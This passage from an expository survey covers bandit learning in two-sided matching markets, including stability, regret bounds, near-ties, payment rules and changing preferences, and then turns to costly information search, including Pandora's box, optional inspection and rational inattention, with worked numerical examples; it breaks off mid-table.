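Hosseini and colleagues simulated 200 random markets with 20 players and 20 arms. With the same number of samples, their algorithm found stable matchings more often than uniform sampling or conflict-avoiding UCB. Its regret against the player-optimal matching was higher than that of uniform sampling with players proposing, as the theory predicts. In markets with a single stable matching, its regret fell to zero faster than uniform sampling's did.

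### When neither side knows its preferences

This method requires one side of the market to know its preferences. In many markets both sides are learning, as when employers try out workers who are also finding out which jobs suit them. Each match gives both partners a sample, so learning on both sides doesn't double the exploration time. But if the algorithm waits for complete rankings, a near-tie in the preferences of anyone on either side can delay everyone.

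Explore-then-commit extends to this setting, with exploration lasting until both sides are confident. Basu compares the regret bounds for earlier methods of this kind. If participants can post public messages, the bound on optimal stable regret is of order K log T/Δ², the same as when only the players are learning. Without such a channel, the bound grows as a power of T rather than logarithmically.

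Basu's own algorithm, in which the platform plays a super-stable matching whenever it can certify one, avoids waiting for near-ties that don't matter. Its regret depends on a version of the admissible gap that requires a super-stable matching instead of a pervasive one. Since every pervasive stable matching is super-stable, Basu's gap is at least as large as the one used by Athanasopoulos and colleagues. The expected number of rounds with an unstable matching is at most

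K + 2π²NK/3 + 96K log T/Δ²,

where Δ is Basu's admissible gap.

Basu gives an example in which this makes a large difference. One version has ten players and ten arms. Each player values the arm with its own number at 0.9, the next arm at 0.8 (a1 follows a10), and all the others at about 0.1, with differences of less than 0.001 between some of these last values. Each arm values the player before it at 0.1 and everyone else at about 0.9.

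Matching each player with the arm of the same number gives every player its first choice. To certify that this matching is stable, each player only has to learn that its top two arms are better than the rest, and each arm has to learn that the player with its number is better than the player numbered just before. All these gaps are at least 0.69, so the bound over a million rounds is about 28,500 unstable rounds. If the bound depended on the smallest gap overall, it would be far more than a million.

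These comparisons don't show that the matching is the best stable one for the players. If every player preferred the next arm to its own, they could all switch to the next arm and the new matching would also be stable. To rule this out, at least one player has to learn that it prefers its own arm to the next one. The gap between those two arms is only 0.1, so the admissible gap is 0.1 for the player-optimal matching, compared with at least 0.69 for stability. By this measure, proving that the matching is optimal for the players takes nearly 50 times as many samples as proving that it is stable.

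Basu also gives a version without a platform, in which participants exchange proposals and use two shared yes-or-no signals. This adds on the order of N³K unstable rounds, a number that doesn't grow with T. It assumes that participants can send all the necessary messages between rounds of matches.

### Learning from comparisons

In the models so far, each participant receives a numerical reward, but people often find it easier to say which of two options was better. In *Islands of Stability*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study markets where both sides learn only from such comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a positive strength. If a participant's strengths for two options are x and y, the first wins a comparison with probability x/(x + y). For example, an option with strength 0.3 beats one with strength 0.2 in 60 per cent of comparisons.

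The basic algorithm, P2ETG, keeps comparing all the options until everyone's full ranking is clear, then runs deferred acceptance. A second algorithm, PrefLID, lists all the completions of the current partial rankings and finds the stable matchings for each one. If a matching appears on every list, it is super-stable and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, PrefLID picks an uncertain comparison that could help decide between the remaining candidate matchings.

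With no information, there are 6⁶, or 46,656, completions for three participants on each side and more than 10²⁰ for five on each side. PrefLID therefore samples one participant's preferences at a time until the number of completions falls below a limit, which was 20,000 in the experiments. The full list is more useful for choosing what to compare next than for checking for a super-stable matching, since polynomial-time methods, including the one Basu uses, can do that check without it.

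Liu, Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on assigning language models to tasks such as coding and answering medical questions. They used stored benchmark scores to rank the models for each task and the tasks for each model. Both sets of rankings came from the same scores, so there was only one stable matching. To avoid near-ties, they made sure the better option won each comparison with a probability of at least 0.65.

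With three models and three tasks, PrefLID stopped after 189 comparisons and P2ETG after 864. With ten of each, PrefLID finished within 200,000 comparisons in nine runs out of ten, while P2ETG did so in three. But with eight of each, PrefLID used slightly more comparisons, about 112,000 against 102,000. The paper states a theorem that PrefLID never stops later than P2ETG, but the proof wrongly assumes that both algorithms sample in the same way.

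The experiments also show that PrefLID can stop early with the wrong matching if its confidence intervals are too narrow. When Liu, Wang and colleagues made the intervals very narrow, PrefLID stopped quickly and chose the wrong matching in 80 per cent of runs. With wider intervals, it still made one mistake in ten runs of the market with five models and five tasks. They then widened the intervals further until it made no mistakes in 30 test runs. A super-stable matching is stable under every ranking the platform still considers possible, but it may be unstable if the platform has wrongly ruled out the true ranking.

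## What can be guaranteed when options are nearly tied or preferences change?

Most of the regret bounds so far contain log T/Δ², which grows without limit as Δ approaches zero. Over 10,000 rounds, this term exceeds 10,000 once Δ falls below about 0.03, but a player whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 10,000 in that time.

Suppose a single learner chooses among arms for T rounds, and an inferior arm's average reward is Δ below the best arm's. The learner loses at most ΔT by playing that arm, or about (log T)/Δ if it identifies the arm as inferior in time. The smaller of these two losses is largest when Δ = √((log T)/T), where both equal √(T log T). Over 10,000 rounds, the loss per inferior arm is therefore at most about 300, whatever the gap.

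The limit of ΔT does not hold in a matching market because one player's near-tie can cause a larger loss for another player. For example, p1's near-tie of 0.01 caused p2 to lose 0.5 a round.

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback*, trace the problem to the benchmark, which is the total value of the stable matching. Suppose a player values arm a1 at 0.01 and a2 at 0.02, while a1 values the player at 1 and a2 values it at 0.5. The only stable matching pairs the player with a2. If the player's two values swap, the only stable match is with a1. The loss from staying with a2 then rises from zero to 0.51, although no value has changed by more than 0.01. When preferences are fixed, no algorithm can keep this kind of loss small for every possible gap between the player's values.

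### Measuring instability instead of individual loss

Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore measure how far an outcome is from being stable. They also let partners pay each other, as riders pay drivers on Lyft. The platform doesn't know how much anyone on either side values a match, and in each round it chooses both the matching and the payments.

When participants can make payments, two of them form a blocking pair if they could match with each other and agree on a payment that makes both better off. They can do this whenever their match would create more value than the two of them now get in total. A stable outcome therefore has the highest possible total value.

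In the paper's example, a customer values one provider's work at 9 and another's at 12, but the work costs the first provider 5 and the second 10. Hiring the first provider creates a net value of 4, and hiring the second creates 2. In a stable outcome, the customer hires the first and pays between 5 and 7. At a higher price, she and the second provider could both do better if she hired the second instead.

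Now suppose the platform matches her with the second provider at a price of 11. She gains 1, the second provider gains 1, and the first gets nothing. The customer and the first provider have 1 between them but could have 4, a difference of 3. The *subset instability* of an outcome is the largest such difference for any group of participants:

the most the group could get by matching among themselves − what its members get now, including payments.

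It equals the smallest subsidy that would ensure nobody has a reason to leave. Here, a subsidy of 2 to the customer and 1 to the first provider would be enough.

Subset instability is zero exactly when the outcome is stable, and it changes by at most 2(N + K)x if each value in the market changes by at most x. Payments also let p2 compete for its favourite arm by offering the arm money, so p2 depends less on whether p1 has noticed a difference of 0.01.

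### Optimistic prices

The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues keeps an upper confidence bound on how much each participant values each possible partner. In every round, the platform treats these bounds as the true values and finds the matching with the highest total value, along with the payments that would make it stable.

Linear programming gives both at once. The platform assigns each participant a net value, choosing the smallest total for which no pair could create more than their two net values combined. Each participant receives its net value minus its optimistic value for its partner, or pays the difference if this is negative.

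If the optimistic values were true, no group could gain by leaving. The group's alternatives are actually worth no more than their optimistic values, so any real gain must come from overestimating the matches its members already have. Instability is therefore at most the total width of the confidence intervals for the matched pairs. The platform will next get new samples of those pairs, which narrows the intervals.

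After n samples, an interval's width is proportional to 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is about 2√n. Cumulative instability therefore grows like √T, whatever the gap. The table omits logarithmic factors from the bounds. N + K is the total number of participants on both sides, and m is the largest number of participants present in any round.

| Preferences | What the platform knows in advance | Cumulative instability |
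|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | Nothing | (N + K)√(mT) |
| Typed | Which of G types each participant belongs to; everyone of a type has the same preferences | G√(mT) |
| Linear | d features of each participant, but not how much others care about each feature | d√((N + K)mT) |

Suppose 1,000 participants are present in each of a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average instability per participant per round is about 0.03 without structure, 0.01 with preferences linear in ten features, and 0.0003 with ten types. If everyone is always present, no algorithm can improve on the unstructured bound by more than logarithmic factors.

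If leaving the platform costs each participant some amount ε, such as a cancellation fee, the platform can charge people for staying and even profit from learning. Its income exceeds the cost of learning after (N + K)/ε² rounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

These guarantees apply to the market as a whole and do not separately limit any one player's losses. They also assume honest feedback and a market where payments are acceptable.

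For markets without payments, such as college admissions, Jagadeesan and colleagues define a second measure of instability, the smallest subsidy that would remove every blocking pair. By this measure, the centralised UCB algorithm of Liu and colleagues has cumulative instability of order (N + K)^(3/2)·√T, again for any gap. But this guarantee protects p2 much less, because a subsidy of 0.01 to p1 would remove the blocking pair. The instability is therefore at most 0.01 even while p2 loses 0.5. The player-pessimal stable matching also has zero instability by this measure.

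### Payment rules that leave one stable matching

Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, ask what payments can do for individuals. Both sides of the market are learning, and everyone reports upper confidence bounds. The platform announces a payment rule at the start. Each round, it runs deferred acceptance on the payoffs people would receive after payments.

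Cen and Shah want every matching to be stable under the current reports, and everyone on both sides to have optimal stable regret of order log T. Without payments, this is impossible in a market with several stable matchings, because the best stable matching for the players is the worst for the arms. Explore-then-Gale-Shapley achieves low optimal stable regret only for the players, and it does not guarantee stability while they explore.

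One rule that works is that the partner who values the match more pays the other partner half the difference. If an athlete values lessons at 10 and the coach values them at 4, the athlete pays 3 and both end up with 7. Because partners always value their match equally under this rule, the pair with the highest shared value must match, then the highest pair among those left, and so on. Without ties, this gives exactly one stable matching, so the optimal and pessimal benchmarks are the same.

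The total value is also at least half the maximum, because each pair formed this way rules out at most two pairs from the best possible matching, and neither is worth more than the new pair.

Other rules achieve less. If everyone pays a fixed share, less than 100 per cent, of what a match is worth to them, their rankings stay the same, so the problem remains. If the share is 100 per cent, nobody gains from any match, so every matching is stable and the platform can choose any of them. Cen and Shah also prove that a suitable rule exists in which each provider charges every customer the same price, but the rule in their proof doesn't guarantee a high total value.

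They call an outcome unfair if some participants have regret of order log T while others have regret that grows faster. This standard is weak because an outcome counts as fair even if everyone's regret grows in proportion to T, or if one participant's logarithmic regret is a thousand times another's.

The bound also depends on a gap. With at least as many players as arms, it is of order N²K log T/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between shared values. Payments can widen a gap. If a player values two arms at 0.51 and 0.50, and the arms value the player at 0.3 and 0.9, the shared values are 0.405 and 0.70. Payments can also create a tie. If the player instead values the arms at 0.9 and 0.3, both shared values are 0.6.

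The stability guarantee is weaker than that of Jagadeesan and colleagues because a pair that leaves must still follow the platform's payment rule. People also have a reason to understate how much they want a partner, since doing so lets them pay less.

### Sharing the good matches

Without payments, exact ties can mean that no stable matching is best for every player. *Stable Matching with Ties* (Lin, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which both arms rank p1 first, p2 second and p3 third.

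| | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player p1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player p2 | 1 | 0 |
| Player p3 | 0 | 1 |

If p1 takes a1, p3 gets a2 and p2 gets nothing. If p1 takes a2, p2 gets a1 and p3 gets nothing. Both matchings are stable, since a blocking pair requires both members to be strictly better off. Each player gets 1 in at least one of the two matchings, so each has an *optimal stable share* of 1, but three players can't each get 1 from only two arms.

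The platform can rotate between matchings instead. Alternating between the two stable ones gives p2 and p3 half their share. Adding a third day, when p2 and p3 work and p1 rests, gives everyone two-thirds. That third matching isn't stable, because p1 wants to work and both arms prefer p1.

Giving up stability in this way raises the guarantee much more in large markets. If the platform uses only stable matchings, some markets with N players leave a player with no more than 2/N of its share on average. If the platform can use any matching, Lin and colleagues can guarantee every player at least 1/⌊log₂ N + 2⌋ (rounding the denominator down). With 1,000 players, the guarantee rises from at most 0.2 per cent to about 9 per cent. No method can guarantee more than the order of 1/log N in every market.

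Their algorithm works like a rota:

1. Make a copy of each arm for each of ⌊log₂ N + 2⌋ days.
2. Let each player rank all the copies by value, putting earlier days first when values are equal.
3. Run player-proposing deferred acceptance on the copies, so that each player gets one arm on one day.
4. Pick one of the days at random each round, and use its matching.

The example has three days. Player p1 gets a1 on the first day, p2 gets a1 on the second, and p3 gets a2 on the first. The platform can then give the unused days to players who want them. The proof shows that each player's one day is at least as good as that player's optimal stable share. If it weren't, the chain of players competing for the same copies would have to include more than N players.

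No player can gain by misreporting its preferences. The players and arms matched on a given day form no blocking pairs, but resting players may still want to replace a matched player.

### Deciding whether a near-tie is a tie

A platform that uses the rota while learning must decide when to stop trying to tell two arms apart. In the algorithm by Lin and colleagues, players first rotate through the arms for at most T₀ rounds. If every player can rank their top N arms by then, the platform runs deferred acceptance, and otherwise it uses the rota.

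When T₀ is about T^(2/3), the players' optimal stable regret is of order K log T/Δ² for gaps larger than about T^(−1/3). For smaller gaps, the theorem guarantees players only the promised fraction of their share, minus a total loss of order (K log T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). These rates omit large constants, so with ten arms and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees the first bound only if the gap is above about 0.5.

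A longer exploration period, T/(2 log T), extends the first result to gaps of about T^(−1/2), but players with smaller gaps are then guaranteed a slightly smaller fraction of their share.

Lin and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. They construct two markets with four players and four arms that differ in only one of the top player's values. That value determines what the other three players should get. The platform has to sample it many times to tell the markets apart, but if there is a tie, the other players lose too much from those samples.

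Kong's bound for markets with indifference depends on the smallest nonzero gap, so it avoids the problem for exact ties but not for near-ties, such as two arms that differ by 0.001. The bound also uses the pessimal benchmark.

### Preferences that depend on changing features

A near-tie does less damage if it doesn't last. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026) studies players whose value for an arm is a weighted sum of d features. For example, a freelancer may always weigh pay and difficulty the same way, while the jobs on offer change from day to day. The platform sees the features before each round but has to learn the weights. The benchmark is the player-optimal stable matching for that round.

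In the first version of the model, the features are random draws from a fixed distribution. The algorithm starts with a guess for Δ, a gap that near-ties may violate in a small share of rounds. It explores whenever some arm's features differ too much from those a player has already tried, and otherwise runs deferred acceptance on the estimated values. If too many rounds contain near-ties, it divides its guess by √2 and restarts learning. Optimal stable regret is of order log² T/Δ². An earlier method, in *Dynamic Matching Bandit For Two-Sided Online Markets* (2022), required a known gap that held in every round.

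Another bound does not depend on Δ. Suppose the probability that a round's smallest gap is below x is at most proportional to x. Learning values to within x takes about 1/x² rounds. After that, about xT rounds still contain a gap too small to resolve, and someone may lose a fixed amount in each. The two losses balance when x is T^(−1/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3). Lin and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

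This bound guarantees each player their full optimal stable share, minus the learning loss. When preferences are fixed, no such guarantee can hold for every gap. The bound depends on near-ties being rare and on the weighted sum correctly describing what players want.

The second version no longer assumes that features are random, since clients might rewrite their job descriptions to exploit what the platform has learned. An adversary could then produce a near-tie in every round. In rounds where all gaps are above a chosen threshold, the benchmark is still the full optimal stable share. In the other rounds, it is the same fraction as before, 1/⌊log₂ N + 2⌋ (a quarter for four players), of the best a player could get in any approximately stable matching. With a threshold of about T^(−1/3), the loss against this mixed benchmark is again about T^(2/3).

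### Preferences that jump

If players' preferences change, old samples can mislead them. *Competing Bandits in Time Varying Matching Markets* (Muthirayan, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2022) considers sudden changes, such as a freelancer's work getting worse because of illness. Its platform runs centralised UCB but makes all players discard their data and start again every H rounds.

Let L be the number of changes over T rounds, counting each player's value for each arm separately. A change can spoil the rest of the H-round period in which it occurs, so L changes can spoil up to about LH rounds. Relearning takes about (log H)/Δ² rounds in each of the T/H periods. Setting H = √(T/L) gives pessimal stable regret of order √(LT)·(1 + 1/Δ²), up to logarithmic factors and a constant that can be exponential in the size of the market.

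With a million rounds and 100 changes, players would restart every 100 rounds. But even with a gap of 0.5, the analysis allows about 115 rounds to correct one mistaken comparison, so the bound is useful only over much longer horizons.

Muthirayan and colleagues also assume that every gap is at least Δ in every round. Two arms can then swap places in a player's ranking only through an abrupt change, because a gradual one would shrink the gap between them below Δ.

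The platform has to know L to choose H. If it doesn't know L, it can treat different restart periods as the arms of another bandit problem and learn which works best. This adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret bound, and the guarantee then covers only the players' combined regret.

### Preferences that drift

*Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets* (Ghosh, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) allows mean rewards to change gradually, by at most s per round, and assumes the players know s. There is no central platform, but all arms must rank the players in the same order.

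The top player explores until one arm is clearly best, then commits to it for a period that depends on its lead and on s. If an arm leads by 0.1 and s is one millionth, the lead will last at least 50,000 rounds. When the period ends, the player explores again.

A lower-ranked player can commit only while everyone above it is committed. If p1 starts exploring again, p2 must also explore to avoid repeated collisions, even if its own preferences haven't changed. Ghosh and colleagues call this forced exploration. It eventually ends when preferences are fixed, but it can recur when they change.

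The analysis divides the T rounds into blocks whose length is proportional to s^(−2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). In each block, the top player loses about K log T/Δ, where Δ is that player's gap averaged over recent rounds. The second player's loss also includes a term of order K log T/Δ². The regret is logarithmic only within a block, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as logarithmic. If s stays fixed as T grows, the number of blocks and the bound both grow in proportion to T.

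The players also need a public message board to announce their commitments. They don't need it if preferences drift about K times more slowly, but then, with more than two players, a rejected player must be told who won the arm. In simulations with three players and four arms, the top player did about as well as under UCB-D3, the earlier algorithm for fixed preferences, and the other two did much better.

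Lin and colleagues (2026) cite only these two approaches to limiting how much preferences jump or drift. Their algorithm can track rankings that change every round, but it assumes the weights behind those rankings are fixed.

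## How does the cost of information change what a person prefers and chooses?

Unlike a player in the bandit models, a student choosing a university can spend time or money investigating her options before she is matched. Which universities would admit her depends on other students, but suppose for now that she already has several offers, so only her own decisions matter.

### Where to look first

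The standard model comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). A student chooses among K options. She doesn't know the value vᵢ of option i, but she knows how likely each possible value is, and the values are independent. Inspecting option i costs cᵢ and reveals vᵢ exactly. She can inspect options in any order, stop at any time, and go back to any option she has inspected, but she can't take an option without inspecting it. She wants to maximize the expected value of the option she takes minus her total inspection costs.

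Weitzman gives each option a reservation index rᵢ, which solves

E[max(vᵢ − rᵢ, 0)] = cᵢ.

Suppose she already has a fallback worth rᵢ. Inspecting option i helps her only if it turns out to be better than the fallback. The left-hand side is the average improvement, which here equals the cost of inspecting. She should therefore inspect option i only if her fallback is worth less than rᵢ. For an option that is worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the index is R − c/p.

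Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues (2020), in *Information Acquisition in Matching Markets*, give an example with three universities, where each visit costs 2.

| | Value if good | Probability of being good | Expected value minus cost | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 8 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Option 2 | 6 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Option 3 | 7 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 |

Weitzman's rule is to inspect options in descending order of their indices, and to stop once the best value found so far is above every remaining index. The student therefore visits option 1 and takes it if it is worth 8. Otherwise she visits option 2 and takes it if it is worth 6, and she visits option 3 only if both have disappointed her. This plan yields

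(4 − 2) + 1/2 × (3 − 2) + 1/4 × (7/3 − 2) ≈ 2.58.

If she starts with either of the other options, she gets at most 2.08. If she visits all three regardless, she always finds the best one, worth 6.17 on average, but spends 6 on visits and is left with 0.17.

In this example the indices put the options in the same order as expected value minus cost, but Weitzman shows that the two orders can differ. A company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through a version without delays or interest. Alpha's expected saving minus cost is 62.5 and omega's is 28, so alpha would be the better choice if the company could develop only one. But alpha's index is 70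 and omega's is 140, so the company should start with omega.

Starting with omega is better because nothing the company could learn about alpha would make it skip omega, which is still worth trying even if alpha would save 100. If omega succeeds, which happens a fifth of the time, the company doesn't need alpha and saves the 15 it would have spent on it. This raises the expected payoff from 75 to 78. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin (2025) note in *The Gittins Index* that always inspecting the option with the largest immediate expected gain can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

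An option's index doesn't depend on how bad its bad outcomes are, because a person can always fall back on another option. The index rises when the good outcomes become better but rarer and the average stays the same. Other things being equal, she should first inspect the options with a small chance of a very good outcome.

### Why the rule works

Weitzman's proof compares different orders of inspection and is rather technical. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a shorter proof based on an imaginary investor.

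Suppose the investor pays for all the student's inspections. In return, if she takes an option worth more than its index, the investor gets the excess. By definition of the index, the excess averages cᵢ, so the investor breaks even as long as she takes every option that turns out to be worth more than its index. If she ever leaves one behind, the investor loses money on average.

Under this deal the student pays nothing to inspect, and an option gives her the smaller of vᵢ and rᵢ, known as its capped value. Since the investor can't make a profit on average, the two of them together can't expect more than the capped value of the option she takes. No plan can therefore yield more than

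E[max over i of min(vᵢ, rᵢ)].

Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. When she finds an option worth more than its index, it is also worth more than the lower indices of the options she hasn't inspected, so she stops and takes it, and the investor breaks even. The option she takes always has the highest capped value. In the three-university example, the capped values of good options are 4, 2 and 1, so the expected maximum is 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/12 × 1, which is again 2.58.

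### Choices that look like preferences

Armstrong (2016), in *Ordered Consumer Search*, and Choi, Dai and Kim (2018), in *Consumer Search and Price Competition*, also found that someone who searches this way ends up with the same option as if they had known all the capped values from the start and picked the highest.

Suppose the true values of the three universities are 0, 6 and 7. The student visits option 1 and finds that it is worth 0, then visits option 2 and finds that it is worth 6. She stops there because option 3 has an index of only 1, so she never learns that option 3 is better. Stopping is still the right choice, because another visit would cost 2 for a 1/3 chance of gaining 1.

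The capped values are 0, 2 and 1, so she behaves as if she ranked option 2 first, option 3 second and option 1 last. This holds for any set of offers. If only options 1 and 3 admit her, she takes option 3, and if only options 2 and 3 do, she takes option 2. An observer would see consistent choices and could easily mistake them for her preferences, but if she knew everything, she would put option 3 first. She also can't report in advance the ranking she will act on, because it depends on values she hasn't yet seen.

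The difference also shows up in aggregate. Take 1,200 students who face the same probabilities and whose values are independent.

| | Choices after costly search | Choices with full information |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Option 2 | 300 | 200 |
| Option 3 | 100 | 200 |
| None | 200 | 200 |

Three times as many students choose option 2 as option 3, but with full information equal numbers would choose each. If a visit to option 3 cost 1.5 instead of 2, its index would rise from 1 to 2.5 and students would visit it before option 2. The number choosing option 3 would then double to 200, even though nobody's values had changed.

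Some evidence suggests that people search in a deliberate order. Armstrong cites data on online book buyers, in which about 40 per cent of those who looked at several sellers went back to an earlier one, usually before trying them all. This makes sense if the sellers had different indices, because a buyer who thought all the sellers were alike beforehand would go back only after trying every one.

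### When one visit informs several choices

The consistent ranking disappears if one inspection reveals something about more than one option. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of a student who has to travel to a city with two colleges. Suppose the trip costs 2 and reveals the values of both colleges, each worth 6 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. The student also has an offer from a local college that she knows is worth 3.

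If only one of the city colleges admits her, the trip gains her 3 with probability 1/2. The expected gain of 1.5 doesn't cover the cost, so she chooses the local college. If both admit her, the probability that at least one is good is 3/4, so the expected gain is 2.25 and she makes the trip. She may then find that only the first college is good and choose it. The second college's offer has led her to choose the first over the local one, which no fixed ranking of the colleges can explain.

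Zhang (2026) shows in *Nested Search* that an index rule is still optimal when information comes in stages like this, as when a house-hunter looks at a neighbourhood, then a street, then a house. But the index of an early stage depends on everything it leads to. With one college, the index of the city trip is 2, which is below the local college's value of 3. With both, it is 3.33, which is above it.

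### Taking an option unseen

Zhang's result, like Weitzman's, requires the student to inspect an option fully before taking it, but universities usually don't. In the three-university example, if she can accept an offer without a visit, her best plan is to take option 1 unseen, which is worth 4 on average, compared with 2.58 under Weitzman's rule. All 1,200 students then choose option 1, including the 600 for whom it is worth nothing.

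*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies this version of the problem. When only one option is uninspected, the student's choice depends on her fallback. If the fallback is above the reservation index, she keeps it. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the *backup value*, she takes the option without visiting, because a visit is unlikely to change her mind. If it is between the two, she visits before deciding.

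With more options, the right order can change. In Doval's example each visit costs 0.25.

| | Possible values | Probabilities | Mean | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 1, 2, 5 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| School B | 0, 3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The student would start with A if visits were compulsory, but she should start with B when they are optional. If B is worth 0, she takes A without visiting it, since A can't be worse. If B is worth 3, she visits A to see whether it is worth 5. This plan yields 2.625, compared with about 2.56 for starting with A and 2.5 for taking A unseen. A is the better school to visit, but it is also the better one to accept without a visit, and visiting it first rules out that option.

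There may not even be a fixed order. Doval adds a school C, which the student should visit first because it has a small chance of being worth 10. If C is worth nothing, she should visit B next, as before. If C gives her a decent fallback, accepting A blind is less useful and she can go back to starting with A. (At the value of 1.5 in Doval's example the two orders tie exactly, but at 1.75 starting with A is strictly better.)

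Weitzman's order still applies in some cases, such as when all inspections cost the same and the options have the same mean and can be ranked by how spread out they are. The riskiest option is then the best to inspect and the worst to take unseen, so the two choices don't conflict.

*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that works for every large set of options. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, compare two simple plans. One follows Weitzman's rule as if inspection were compulsory, and the other takes the option with the highest mean without inspecting it. The best plan's payoff comes partly from options it inspects and partly from options it takes without inspection. The first simple plan earns at least as much as the first part,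 and the second earns at least as much as the second part, so the better of the two earns at least half of the optimum.

A student can do better by deciding in advance which option she would take only without inspecting it, and using Weitzman's rule for the others. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best plan of this kind achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 80 per cent with two options. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, 80 per cent is the exact guarantee for any number of options. They also describe algorithms that get as close to the optimum as desired, although greater accuracy requires more computation. *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection* (2024) extends approximation to problems where a person must choose a combination of options and minimise the total cost. It uses randomisation to turn optional inspection into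 compulsory inspection.

### Choosing how closely to look

In all these models, an inspection has fixed content, but people can often decide how much to find out. An employer, for example, chooses how long to interview a candidate and what to ask. The economist Christopher Sims introduced *rational inattention*, an approach in which a person can choose any kind of noisy information, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes.

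The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If one has a probability of 90 per cent, the entropy is 0.33. Information that takes someone from an even chance to 90 per cent certainty either way therefore reduces entropy by about 0.37 and costs 0.37λ, where λ is the price of a unit of information.

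Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what a person who buys information in this way will choose. If the true values are v₁, …, v_K, the probability of choosing option i is

pᵢ·exp(vᵢ/λ) / (p₁·exp(v₁/λ) + … + p_K·exp(v_K/λ)).

Here pᵢ is the overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over all the values the person thinks possible. It reflects how promising the option looked beforehand, and it is part of the solution rather than something to be assumed. (Matějka and McKay write the same formula with a weight αᵢ = λ log pᵢ added to each value.)

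Suppose two options look alike beforehand, but one is worth 1 and the other 0. The person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if λ is 1, and 98 per cent if λ is 0.25. So identical people with identical values can choose differently, which never happens under Weitzman's rule when the order of inspection is fixed. As the cost of information rises, choices depend less on true values and more on prior beliefs.

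When all options look alike beforehand, the weights cancel out and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, perhaps the most common model of choice in economics. The logit has a well-known weakness with duplicates. If someone is equally likely to choose either of two options, adding a copy of one gives each of the three a probability of one-third, so the duplicated option's total probability rises from one-half to two-thirds. A rationally inattentive person who knows that two options are the same treats them as one, so their combined probability stays at one-half.

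### How a new option can help an old one

Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make a person more likely to choose an existing one. Suppose a job seeker doesn't know whether a firm is growing or shrinking and thinks the two equally likely. She has an offer from elsewhere, and λ is 1.

| | Firm is growing | Firm is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Job elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sales job at the firm | 1 | 0 |
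| Restructuring job at the firm | −2 | 2 |

If she can choose only between the first two, she learns nothing and always takes the job elsewhere. Even perfect information would raise her average payoff only from 0.7 to 0.85, and it would cost 0.69.

Now the firm also offers her the restructuring job. Perfect information would raise her payoff to 1.5, so it makes sense to investigate. By the formula, she takes the sales job 96 per cent of the time if the firm is growing and 14 per cent of the time if it is shrinking, or 55 per cent overall. She never takes the job elsewhere. The sales job is no better than before, but the added offer gives her a reason to find out whether the firm is growing.

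The trip to the city with two colleges had the same effect for the same reason. A random utility model can't produce this effect. In such a model, each option's value to a person includes some random noise and the person picks the option with the highest value, so adding a new option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

### Testing whether choices fit costly learning

Costly learning can produce such odd choices, but it can't explain every pattern of choice, as Caplin and Dean (2015) showed in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They suppose that an observer knows what each option is worth in each situation and how often a person chooses it there, but not what the person learned or what the learning cost. If costly learning explains the choices, they must pass two tests.

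One condition is that the person makes good use of what she knows. Suppose the job seeker, with only the first two jobs on offer, takes the sales job 60 per cent of the time when the firm is growing and 50 per cent of the time when it is shrinking. When she takes it, the chance that the firm is growing is 0.6/1.1, or 55 per cent, so the job is worth 0.55 to her on average. She could get 0.7 by taking the job elsewhere whenever she now takes the sales job. The cost of information can't explain her choice, because switching would require no further information.

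The other test concerns how she divides her attention between problems. Suppose she has to guess which of two equally likely statements is true. She is right 90 per cent of the time when a correct answer pays 1, but only 70 per cent of the time when it pays 10, so her total payoff is 0.9 + 7 = 7.9. If she had swapped the attention she gave to the two problems, she would have got 0.7 + 9 = 9.7 for the same total effort. Caplin and Dean require that no such reshuffling, among any number of problems, would raise her total payoff.

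They proved that choices pass both tests exactly when some cost of information can explain them. That cost doesn't have to be based on entropy, so passing the tests is much weaker evidence for Matějka and McKay's formula than for costly learning in general. The tests are also hard to apply outside experiments. Admissions data, for example, show which university a student chose, but not what each one would really have been worth to her.

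### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

Suppose a student whose true values are 0, 6 and 7 used to choose option 2, and a similar student now chooses option 3. At least three changes could explain the new choice.

| What changed for option 3 | From | To | New index |
|---|---|---|---|
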